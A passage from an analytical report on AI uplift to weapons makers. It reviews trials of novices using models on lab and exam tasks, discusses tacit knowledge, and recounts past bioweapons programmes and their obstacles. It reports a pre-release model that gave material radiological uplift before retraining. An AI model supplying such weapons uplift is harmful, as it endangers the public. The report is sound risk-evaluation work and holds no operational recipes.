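Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors and handle poorly written prompts better. A repeat of the trial might well find more uplift, though novices would still have to ask for the better advice, understand it and be able to carry it out.

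Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory also encountered wrong advice while designing the other hands-on study, the pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a text-based reasoning model, seemed to fix that problem, although some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

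The pilot had ten participants, who were laboratory employees with no bench experience. They had about three days to complete a routine experiment with harmless bacteria. Five could use o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group had finished, but the paper is inconsistent about whether two or three had finished in the internet-only group.

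Three finishers against one is weak evidence that the model helped. If the model made no difference and the same four people would have finished in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the model group about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their task was too easy and recommended tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete. The Active Site trial shows the risk of making tasks too hard, because when almost everybody with a model fails too, there is little to compare between the groups.

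### Exam questions

The results look quite different on written questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The study tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that could be solved at a computer. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with models could consult several at once, while the comparison group had the internet without AI.

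The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of scores. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a very large gain, although novices with models got most questions wrong.

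Participants with models scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they averaged 27.7 per cent against 5.1 per cent for the comparison group. The two groups scored about the same on the eighth, a problem for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper meant participants only had to read the right source rather than find it. If so, much of the models' value to novices on the other benchmarks may have come from finding the right knowledge.

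Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the virology test, for example, the experts averaged 22.2 per cent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take much longer. The comparison is also between novices who had a model and experts who did not.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models averaged 49.2 per cent alone, while novices who could consult them averaged 25.3 per cent. Novices would have done better by copying the models' answers, but they had no reliable way of knowing when to do so. When participants with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

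These figures come from a small sample. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the exam-style questions, alternating between using models and not. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and longer problems, usually one problem each. Participants' lack of biology experience was self-reported, and some had worked on evaluating language models before, which might have made them better than most novices at getting useful answers.

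### Attack plans

Amazon's trial set a long written task for 527 people with some relevant coursework but no completed degree in the field. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a scenario involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and asked for a plan covering everything from acquiring resources to avoiding detection.

The study had three groups. The first wrote a plan using ordinary internet search on one day and revised it with a pre-release AI model on another. The second had only internet search, and the third had the model from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with those the other two groups wrote without the model shows whether it helps people create a plan. Comparing the first group's two versions shows whether it helps them improve one. Each plan's score combined four to six ratings from technical and security experts who did not know whether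 a model had contributed.

| Domain | Instruction from the model that experts rated as expert-level | Average estimated chance of delivering the weapon, from the less optimistic panel | Material uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows show that the quality of a model's answers is a poor guide to uplift. Experts rated the model's teaching almost equally highly in both domains, but only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the study's criteria. The researchers saw the least uplift in biology, where developers have concentrated their testing.

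The model may still have been of some use where the last column reads "No". Chemical plans improved in some practical respects on revision but did not meet the study's criteria, which required gains in both comparisons. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions, so a study with only one of them could have been misleading.

After the radiological result, the company retrained the model and updated its content filters. A repeat of the test no longer showed material uplift. The main limit of the design is that nobody carried out the plans, so the chances in the table are experts' guesses from reading them. A plan that reads well could still fail at the first practical obstacle.

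Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a much smaller exercise. Reflection, an AI company that publishes its models for anyone to download, wanted to know whether Beam, its first model, would add to the risk from similar models already available. It recruited 20 people with no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education, and gave them five hours to write a laboratory plan. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

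The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's points. Reflection concluded from these results that neither model gives novices material uplift in biology.

Strictly speaking, the trial did not measure uplift, because it had no group without a model. The 17 zeros do give the company's conclusion some support. Zero was the lowest possible score, so the model cannot have raised those 17 people's scores. The one high score is harder to dismiss, because an attack needs only one capable person. But a single case among ten cannot show whether such people are common, or whether this participant would have done well without the model.

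### Why written and hands-on results diverge

The Active Site trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues differed far more in their tasks than in their models. Participants in both used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences between models cannot explain much of the contrast between the results on exam questions and those in the laboratory.

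One difference between benchmarks and laboratory work is who frames the problem. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has a dish of cells that looks wrong and must decide what to ask. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a picture in eight weeks, though a photograph might have shown more than their descriptions could. Asking more was not enough, since heavier users did no better at cell culture than light ones.

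One bad decision in a project can also spoil everything that follows, whereas a wrong answer on an exam affects only that question. A novice may not discover the bad decision for days.

A trial that measures only whether novices complete a whole project can also miss a real improvement at one stage. If novices succeed at the first of two stages half the time and at the second one time in ten, 5 per cent will complete both. If a model raises success at the first stage to 90 per cent but doesn't help with the second, 9 per cent will finish. An exam that tested the stages separately would show a gain of 40 percentage points on the first, but a laboratory trial of the whole project would show a gain of four points, which a trial with 150 participants could not reliably detect.

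Some of the difference comes from hands-on work. The popularity of YouTube suggests that novices learned some techniques better by watching than by reading, which fits theories of tacit knowledge. But the effect varies by task. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, and models also seemed to help most on this task.

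The contrast may depend more on whether people answer separate questions or complete a whole project than on whether they work on paper or in a laboratory. The RAND and Amazon trials asked for written attack plans, and neither found material uplift in biology. In the Active Site trial, people with models did somewhat better on most individual steps of laboratory work. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, including their models, participants and scoring. If this explanation is right, a written test could better predict laboratory results by requiring a long chain of dependent decisions.

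### Participants with more training

Apart from OpenAI's early study with GPT-4, none of these trials measured what a model adds to a skilled scientist's work. The experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues took the tests without AI, and those in the Amazon trial graded other people's plans.

Among the other trials, RAND's came closest. Mouton and colleagues recommended that each of the 12 main teams include someone with relevant biological experience, so their null result is not purely about novices. They added three teams without biologists to explore the effect of prior knowledge, but gave all three a language model. There was no similar team limited to the internet, so nobody could tell how much the model had helped them. The researchers also thought differences between team members had probably affected the plans much more than access to a model had.

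Hong and colleagues checked whether people with more biological experience gained more from the models, and found no sign of it in cell culture. However, nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant practice, so comparing its participants is a poor basis for predictions about someone with ten years of practice.

The reasons for the novices' disappointing results could imply either larger or smaller gains for experts. Hong and colleagues think experts' better questions and judgement may explain why other researchers have reported that scientists work faster with AI. But an expert who can spot a wrong answer may already know the right one, and would then gain little. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts from neighbouring fields may benefit from using AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. They would have the practical skills that novices lack but still have something to learn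 from the model.

Active Site hopes to extend its methods to other skill levels, including doctoral students. Repeating the 2025 trial with experienced molecular biologists would probably reveal little, because many could complete the tasks without a model. A model might help them work faster or attempt work that has no established procedure, but the trial's main measure would capture neither.

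## How much protection does tacit knowledge give, and against whom?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice or from colleagues and find hard to write down. For example, a trainee who memorises a surgeon's detailed description of an operation will still be unable to perform it. Tacit knowledge is a common reason for doubting that a language model could turn a novice into a weapon maker, since a model supplies mainly words. But the research behind the idea is older than language models, and much of it concerns trained scientists.

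### From Polanyi to nuclear weapons

The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century as part of an argument against state planning of science. According to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), he reasoned that if much of what researchers know is too personal for a government to possess, only researchers can manage research. His best-known summary of the idea was that "we can know more than we can tell".

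In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. They needed contact with people who already had the knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls describing the process as more like learning a language than gathering separate pieces of information.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi then applied the idea of tacit knowledge to weapons. They define it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Most of the later disagreement is about whether this knowledge cannot be made explicit or just has not been.

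In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections to argue that people hold the know-how, so a second group that obtains the documents still has to work much of it out again, as Soviet scientists did with plans from a spy. A country can therefore also lose the knowledge. If its designers retire without training successors, a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention, and in that qualified sense the country would have "uninvented" the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that make disarmament harder to reverse.

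None of these writers treats tacit knowledge as an absolute barrier. In a newspaper article about their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably wouldn't stop a weapons programme, but would make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

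The protection a delay gives depends on how long the attacker is willing to keep trying. Righetti's estimates suggest that most lone attackers would give up within months, so a delay of a few years would effectively stop them, but a government can fund the work for the extra years.

The barrier can also shrink over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime*, argue that information and communications technology has contributed to a partial erosion of tacit knowledge. They wrote this long before people could ask chatbots about failed experiments.

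### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

Researchers have divided tacit knowledge in several ways. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay for SecureBio by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, divides it into weak, somatic and communal knowledge.

Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could explain but usually doesn't. A baker may know that flour from a certain mill needs less water, but the recipe doesn't mention it because nobody asked. Collins calls this "relational" knowledge and thinks it stays tacit for ordinary reasons, such as people keeping secrets or not realising what a learner needs to hear.

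Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. The standard example is knowing how to ride a bicycle, and another is a surgeon's sense of how hard to pull on a stitch.

Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team. A restaurant kitchen can serve two hundred people even though no cook could explain how the whole service works. If half the cooks leave, the others keep their own skills, but the kitchen may no longer be able to run the service.

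Collins's own third kind, "collective" knowledge, covers judgements that depend on living in a society, such as how uneven a loaf can be before it is unacceptable. This is the only kind that Collins cannot foresee anyone putting into words. Bodily skill can be explained in principle. A physicist can write down how a bicycle stays upright, for example, but the equations won't help a beginner to ride one. Putting a skill into words is therefore different from enabling someone else to learn it from those words, and people often confuse the two when arguing about AI.

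### The argument about biological weapons

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley brought the idea of tacit knowledge to biology. According to one reviewer, Vogel's book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticises threat assessments that concentrate on technical factors and neglect the social setting in which scientists work. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), where that summary appears, discusses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on the barriers to biological weapons.

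Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms behave less predictably than metals, so people need more practice to handle them. A written procedure records only what its authors could express, and it describes work in their laboratory, with their equipment and staff. Anyone who follows it elsewhere has to adapt it, which takes skill that isn't in the document. A complete weapon also requires more kinds of expertise than any one person has, so a programme depends on how well its members learn from one another. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) finds that intangible obstacles weigh especially heavily on covert programmes, because hiding the work restricts the spread of knowledge.

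In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the same reasoning to AI. A model's instructions only add to the explicit knowledge that was already plentiful. Users without training can't tell when the instructions are wrong, and even correct instructions don't give them manual skill or the ability to adjust to local conditions.

Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the 2016 roundtable, objected that the book never clearly defines success. A programme might fail to make the weapon its army wanted and still make something that could kill a great many people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a working weapon is one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition, the American and Soviet programmes succeeded, even though the military was dissatisfied, while those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo did not.

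Hymans has a point that the reply doesn't fully answer. How much tacit knowledge attackers need depends on how well their weapon has to work, and armies set high standards. Evidence that states struggled to make reliable weapons may therefore overstate the difficulty for someone who would accept an unreliable one.

### Whether a model can put know-how into words

Brent and McKelvey of RAND argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that developers' safety assessments are too reassuring because they wrongly presume that tacit knowledge is a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that, by their definition, knowledge is no longer tacit once someone can put it into words. Brent and McKelvey therefore break down what people usually call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities, and argue that a model can give guidance on each.

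Brent and McKelvey offer two main pieces of evidence. The first is the case of the Norwegian far-right terrorist who made explosives in 2011 with no real scientific training and learned largely from online sources. The second is their conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding virology procedure. They judged the models' guidance to be accurate.

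The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can acquire practical skill without a teacher. The bomber still needed that skill and had to develop it by solving one unexpected problem after another through trial and error, which is how MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect people to rebuild missing know-how. The case is also a single success from chemistry, and nobody knows how many others tried something similar and failed. Olvera, who defends the barrier in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, whereas in biology a stray organism multiplies.

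The conversations are better evidence, but they show only that a model can state the advice. Brent and McKelvey asked the questions and judged the answers themselves, so the exercise can't show how a novice would have fared. It also didn't test whether anyone could carry out the advice. The Active Site trial tested both and found no clear gain, but Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of that result to wrong advice.

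The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper makes a good case that much laboratory know-how simply has not been written down in one convenient place, and that a model trained on vast amounts of text may well reproduce the tip that a recipe left out. Harvard's Belfer Center similarly expects language models to help users replace some knowledge that used to take decades of experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can make one form of tacit knowledge explicit, but objects to analysts who treat it as the only form. The RAND argument is therefore persuasive for weak tacit knowledge. It shows only that a model can describe somatic skills, and it shows very little about communal knowledge.

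### Skills that take days and judgement that takes years

Jia and colleagues accept that tacit knowledge exists but object to treating it as one barrier. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, they rank skills by how long people take to learn them. Routine manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Following a procedure reliably and recognising common mistakes take weeks to months, and adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years. The judgement to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years to develop and often requires a mentor.

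They consider this last kind of judgement a real barrier for novices, but they object that people call everything on the list "tacit", which makes the easy skills seem as difficult as the hard ones. They think the simplest forms of misuse require only foundational skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems.

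Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory work when they have teachers, equipment and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret. The Active Site trial fits the ranking fairly well, since many novices picked up individual skills within weeks but few completed a whole project.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about the simplest forms of misuse, which is hard to test in public because a convincing demonstration would itself be dangerous. Jia and colleagues discuss laboratory procedures, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley discusses everything up to a working weapon, so both could be right about their own subject.

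A lower tacit-knowledge barrier can raise or lower uplift. If people can learn the manual skills in a few weeks without AI, whatever still holds them back is more likely to be a lack of advice, which a model can supply, so there is more room for uplift. But some of those people would succeed with the internet alone, and their success wouldn't count as uplift.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

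The Virology Capabilities Test is designed to measure practical know-how with written questions. Virology experts developed and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Reflection, which tested its Beam model on part of the benchmark, says the benchmark measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

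Reflection used only the 107 questions that don't require an image. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on these, close to their score on the full test. The text-only version leaves out about three-fifths of the questions, probably including many that most resemble a scientist's work of looking at a dish and noticing that something is wrong.

Olvera says SecureBio's virology evaluation goes far beyond textbook knowledge, but considers it an open question whether such tests capture enough tacit knowledge to predict what people can do in practice. By Brent and McKelvey's definition, no written test can capture tacit knowledge, because knowledge stops being tacit once someone writes it down.

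The test can show whether a model has knowledge that used to be hard to find outside a laboratory. A high score is good evidence that the model can pass on a lot of weak tacit knowledge. The score doesn't measure whether the reader has the manual skill to use that knowledge, or how well a team works together.

The experts' low scores are odd if the test measures what makes a virologist competent, since they are working virologists. Time limits may explain part of this, but a virologist whose experiment fails can also try something else or ask a colleague, which an exam doesn't allow. A model that outscores virologists on the test may give excellent suggestions without being able to replace them.

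Researchers could check the test's value by comparing people's scores with their results in the lab. The closest existing evidence is discouraging. Access to models greatly raised novices' scores on the test but not novices' success in the Active Site trial, though the participants and tasks differed.

### What the theory implies for experts

Much of the evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier comes from trained people who struggled. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about physicists and engineers, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mostly about scientists working for governments. Citing this literature as a reason novices will fail seems inconsistent with assuming, as some researchers do when they design studies, that experts need no help.

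Experts have tacit knowledge in their own speciality but may lack it in neighbouring ones. Dennis reports that the American weapons laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative bomb designer. George Mason University (2024), summarising Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work, likewise reports that even a thorough understanding of biology's civilian uses does not easily become expertise in biological weapons.

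This suggests that experts would gain little from a model. They already know most of what it could offer in their own speciality, and text cannot give them the practice they lack in other fields. They would also have to check its suggestions in the laboratory, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes. Nuclear designers have had comparable help for decades from simulation programs, some with up to a million lines of code. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement.

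But one can equally conclude that experts would gain the most, because advice may be all they lack when they move into a neighbouring field. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley grants that experts are better placed to judge a model's answers, and holds that how fast a group learns depends on the expertise it starts with. In the June 2025 version of their RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey criticise existing benchmarks for overlooking uplift to "already-skilled individuals" as well as to non-experts. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) likewise distinguishes between the risks from "diffusion" and "amplification", and warns that facing both makes a single approach to governance difficult.

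An example with invented numbers shows where the two conclusions differ. Suppose that making good sushi requires both knowing what to do and being able to do it, and that the chance of success is the product of the two chances. A model raises everyone's chance of knowing what to do to 90 per cent but doesn't improve anyone's manual skill.

| Who makes the sushi | Knows what to do, without the model | Can carry it out | Succeeds without the model | Succeeds with the model |
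| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home cook | 20% | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| Pastry chef, if kitchen skills carry over | 30% | 80% | 24% | 72% |
| Pastry chef, if they don't | 30% | 20% | 6% | 18% |
| Sushi chef | 90% | 90% | 81% | 81% |

The sushi chef gains nothing, at least in success rate. The pastry chef gains 48 percentage points if kitchen skills carry over and 12 if they don't, compared with seven for the home cook. How much an expert gains therefore depends on how far the task is from their speciality and how much of their practical skill carries over.

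For a large state programme, communal knowledge also matters. A government can hire or train people with most individual skills, so its main difficulty is getting many specialists to work together. A model that answers one scientist's questions may help least with that, and a trial with individual participants wouldn't detect any such help. An insider has deep knowledge of one speciality, little of the others, and no colleagues they can safely ask. A model that stands in for a missing colleague could therefore help an insider more than it helps a government with a full staff.

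Researchers could test the two predictions by comparing how experienced scientists perform on harmless work just outside their speciality, with and without a model. If those with a model did nearly as well as specialists in that field, they had mainly lacked advice, and uplift to experts could be large. If they needed as many practice attempts as those without one, or still had to bring in someone who had done the work before, they had lacked something that a model couldn't put into text. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks for similar evidence, gathered by watching what working scientists can do with AI, what problems they meet and how they solve them. Trials with novices can't provide this evidence, because novices lack both the advice and the practice.

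## What do past weapons programmes show about skilled people?

Several governments and one large religious group have given trained scientists money, laboratories and years to make biological weapons, and most got much less than they hoped for. Their histories can help predict what a language model would add, because the value of advice depends on what is holding people back. Better technical advice would have changed little if the main problem was bad management, but a model might have changed a lot if the programmes lacked a few crucial specialists it could stand in for.

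### The Soviet Union and the United States

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928. It rebuilt the programme from 1971 and expanded it in secret after signing the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) puts its size at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in 1973 that made medicines and veterinary products as cover. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for the programme.

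Biopreparat recruited talented scientists from the country's best universities. Most newcomers accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs, and nobody told them what the work was for. Managers let the most able into the secret in stages. At the second level of clearance, scientists heard that they were helping to defend the country against an American programme. They learned that the work was offensive only at the third level. Few people knew everything that went on in their own institute, and scientists had orders not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. Many objected to the work but felt they could not safely leave.

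The programme produced working weapons, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues that it achieved little for the effort involved. By the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American programme, despite a 20-year head start. In its last two decades it had far more money and staff, yet it never turned genetically engineered agents into weapons. Smithson, who interviewed over 100 Soviet weapons scientists, describes many successful experiments in altering agents during the same years. Both accounts can be true if individual laboratories did well but the wider programme could not use their results. That would suggest a failure of organisation, although turning a laboratory result into a weapon also takes separate specialist skills.

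Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the Soviet programme's limited progress on several features of the Soviet system. Under Stalin, the followers of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, got rid of many competent biologists. Later, the KGB, the Communist Party and the state trade unions all had representatives in every facility. Staff sometimes faked results, the facilities were far apart, and the programme was so fragmented that one institute's progress didn't spread to the others. The programme made some progress, partly because a few directors and politicians worked around these problems.

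The political scientist Jacques Hymans asks how such a badly managed programme could have accomplished anything. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by letting scientists avoid Moscow's oversight. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the scientists had very little autonomy. The two disagree despite accepting most of the same facts, which shows how hard it is to tell which features of an organisation harmed its work.

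The American programme is a useful comparison because it was legal. A review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book for the Arms Control Association notes that the programme operated before the treaty, when countries could still develop biological weapons. Despite its legal cover and scientific freedom, in almost three decades the United States built a complete system for research, production and testing but never a weapon that suited its military's needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to divided management, repeated reorganisations and low political priority. The programme also had nobody like General Leslie Groves, who had kept politicians informed about the atomic bomb project and kept it funded.

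### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq restarted a faltering programme in 1983 and paid for its unconventional weapons with oil revenue. Smithson estimates that about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians worked on the biological side. In the 1970s, the government had attracted top graduates by offering postgraduate study and foreign travel. By the mid-1980s, loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath Party mattered more than grades or technical skill. The head of research had only just finished a British doctorate in microbiology.

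A handful of people around Saddam Hussein made the important decisions. Scientists competed for favour by proposing pet projects to officials who may not have understood them, and everyone had reason to fear making a mistake. In 1990, Hussein's son-in-law ordered a crash programme. By January 1991, Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads, but United Nations inspectors later concluded that it was still years away from an effective means of delivery.

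Hussein might not have agreed with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that the programme failed. He told officers in 1984 that threatening an enemy with a weapon could achieve more than using it. A government that mainly wants to frighten its neighbours can partly succeed with a weapon that barely works.

South Africa's chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, ran from 1981 to 1995. According to Gould and Folb's *Project Coast* (2002), it worked through three official front companies and several private contractors, and mainly made substances for assassinating the apartheid government's enemies and controlling crowds. They found no evidence that its main biological laboratory produced or stockpiled large quantities of warfare agents.

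Unlike Soviet scientists, the people in charge of Project Coast had too little supervision. The project avoided the armed forces' normal accounting and security checks, and the Surgeon-General, who was responsible for it, failed to control it or its head, Wouter Basson. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accuses Basson of using this freedom for personal gain at the programme's expense, and takes the case as evidence against the idea that scientists do good work when left alone. A South African court acquitted Basson of all the criminal charges in 2002.

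Whether Project Coast failed depends on its purpose. Hymans points out that its main assigned task was to produce assassination weapons, and that death squads used them extensively. In a preface to Gould and Folb's book, Laurie Nathan and Patricia Lewis write that so few people managed to do so much partly because of secrecy and the lack of civilian control. Secrecy protected the small South African team from anyone who might have stopped it, whereas in the Soviet programme it kept scientists from learning from one another.

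### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the group was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its main biological weapons work ran from 1990 to 1993, with a long interruption. The group attempted several biological attacks but apparently harmed nobody. It did kill people with a chemical weapon, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

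The head of the biological programme had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine, followed by doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. By Microsoft's doctoral-level standard, the group arguably had an expert, but this expert was not a microbiologist and lacked practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study based on interviews with members of the group, considered this crucial. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

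Aum also had serious organisational problems. Asahara's whims seem to have set its priorities, and members often lost interest in projects or underestimated the technical difficulties. In 1990, fearing a police raid, the group dismantled its weapons facilities, and it did not resume biological work until 1992. Only about a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the group's crimes, while ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were doing. Aum could therefore consult far fewer people about weapons than it had members.

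Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks that Aum's biological weapons effort failed for several reasons, and that if the group had solved one problem, others would probably still have stopped it. This makes it hard to blame the failure on a single missing specialist, even though Aum clearly lacked one.

In 2001, by contrast, someone posted anthrax spores to media organisations and politicians in the United States, and 22 people developed anthrax, five of whom died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). When the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, it concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute, had acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing their case, so no court tested the evidence.

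The FBI had asked the National Research Council to review its scientific work. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the reviewers found genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask at Ivins's institute. The similarities were consistent with the FBI's account, but investigators had not fully explored other explanations, and the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The reviewers took no position on Ivins's guilt and did not see classified material.

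The Associated Press (2011) reported that the chair of the review called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The Justice Department responded that its case had never depended on science alone, citing an investigation that had taken 600,000 hours and included more than 10,000 interviews. The attribution to Ivins is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but it has not been established.

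If the attribution is right, a single insider avoided most of the problems that troubled the larger programmes. Ivins would already have had the training, the laboratory and authorised access to the material, at his employer's expense. An attacker working alone also doesn't have to coordinate staff or satisfy superiors. Nobody has shown that the attacker lacked any technical knowledge that a model could have supplied. The attack killed five people, far short of mass casualties, but it is unclear whether the attacker wanted to kill more.

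### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons next, which analysts called the "Nth country" problem. In 1964, what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began an experiment to test whether a country with limited resources could design a credible weapon using only unclassified sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, has published the declassified parts of the record.

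Three physicists with recent doctorates took part, though one left before the end. The laboratory had expected the project to take a year, but it lasted until the spring of 1967. In an announcement later that year, the State Department called it a success and said that three people working part-time had produced a workable design in about three years. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted how fully the participants had succeeded. Heavy redactions make these doubts difficult to assess.

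Someone at a later briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same. James Frank, who edited the official report, suggested they could not. The laboratory selected its staff strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The result is therefore evidence about very able people new to weapons design, not about scientists in general.

Unusually, the experiment separated knowledge from organisation. The physicists had to produce a design, but they did not have to obtain nuclear material, build anything, manage a large staff or hide from inspectors. For the design alone, published literature and three years were apparently enough. A model might have helped them finish sooner, but it could not have improved the success rate of a team that succeeded without one. The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the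 result was due to the literature and how much to the physicists' ability.

### Bad management or missing specialists

The table summarises the cases. The last column gives the obstacle that seems most important in the historical accounts, which often mention several.

| Case | Skill | Resources and duration | Outcome | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | Many of the country's best science graduates | About 65,000 staff; began in 1928 and expanded from 1971 | Working weapons, but little return on the later expansion | Secrecy, political interference and fragmentation |
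| United States | Trained scientists with considerable freedom | A complete research and production system; almost three decades | Weapons that did not suit the military | Divided management and low priority |
| Iraq | Some well-trained scientists, but loyalty came to matter more | About 500 staff and oil revenue; 1983 to 1991 | Filled weapons that would probably have worked badly | Fear, political selection and limited expertise |
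| South Africa | A small group of scientists | Three front companies and secret military funds; 1981 to 1995 | Poisons for assassination, but no mass-casualty weapon | Lack of oversight |
| Aum Shinrikyo | A virology graduate and a medical doctor | Millions of dollars; 1990 to 1993, with a break | No known casualties from biological weapons | Lack of relevant experience and erratic leadership |
| Anthrax letters | One biodefence scientist, if the FBI is right | An employer's laboratory; preparation time unknown | 22 people ill, of whom five died | None evident |
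| Nth Country Experiment | Three highly selected physicists | Support from a national laboratory; about three years | A design that officials judged workable | Time, since nobody had to build the weapon |

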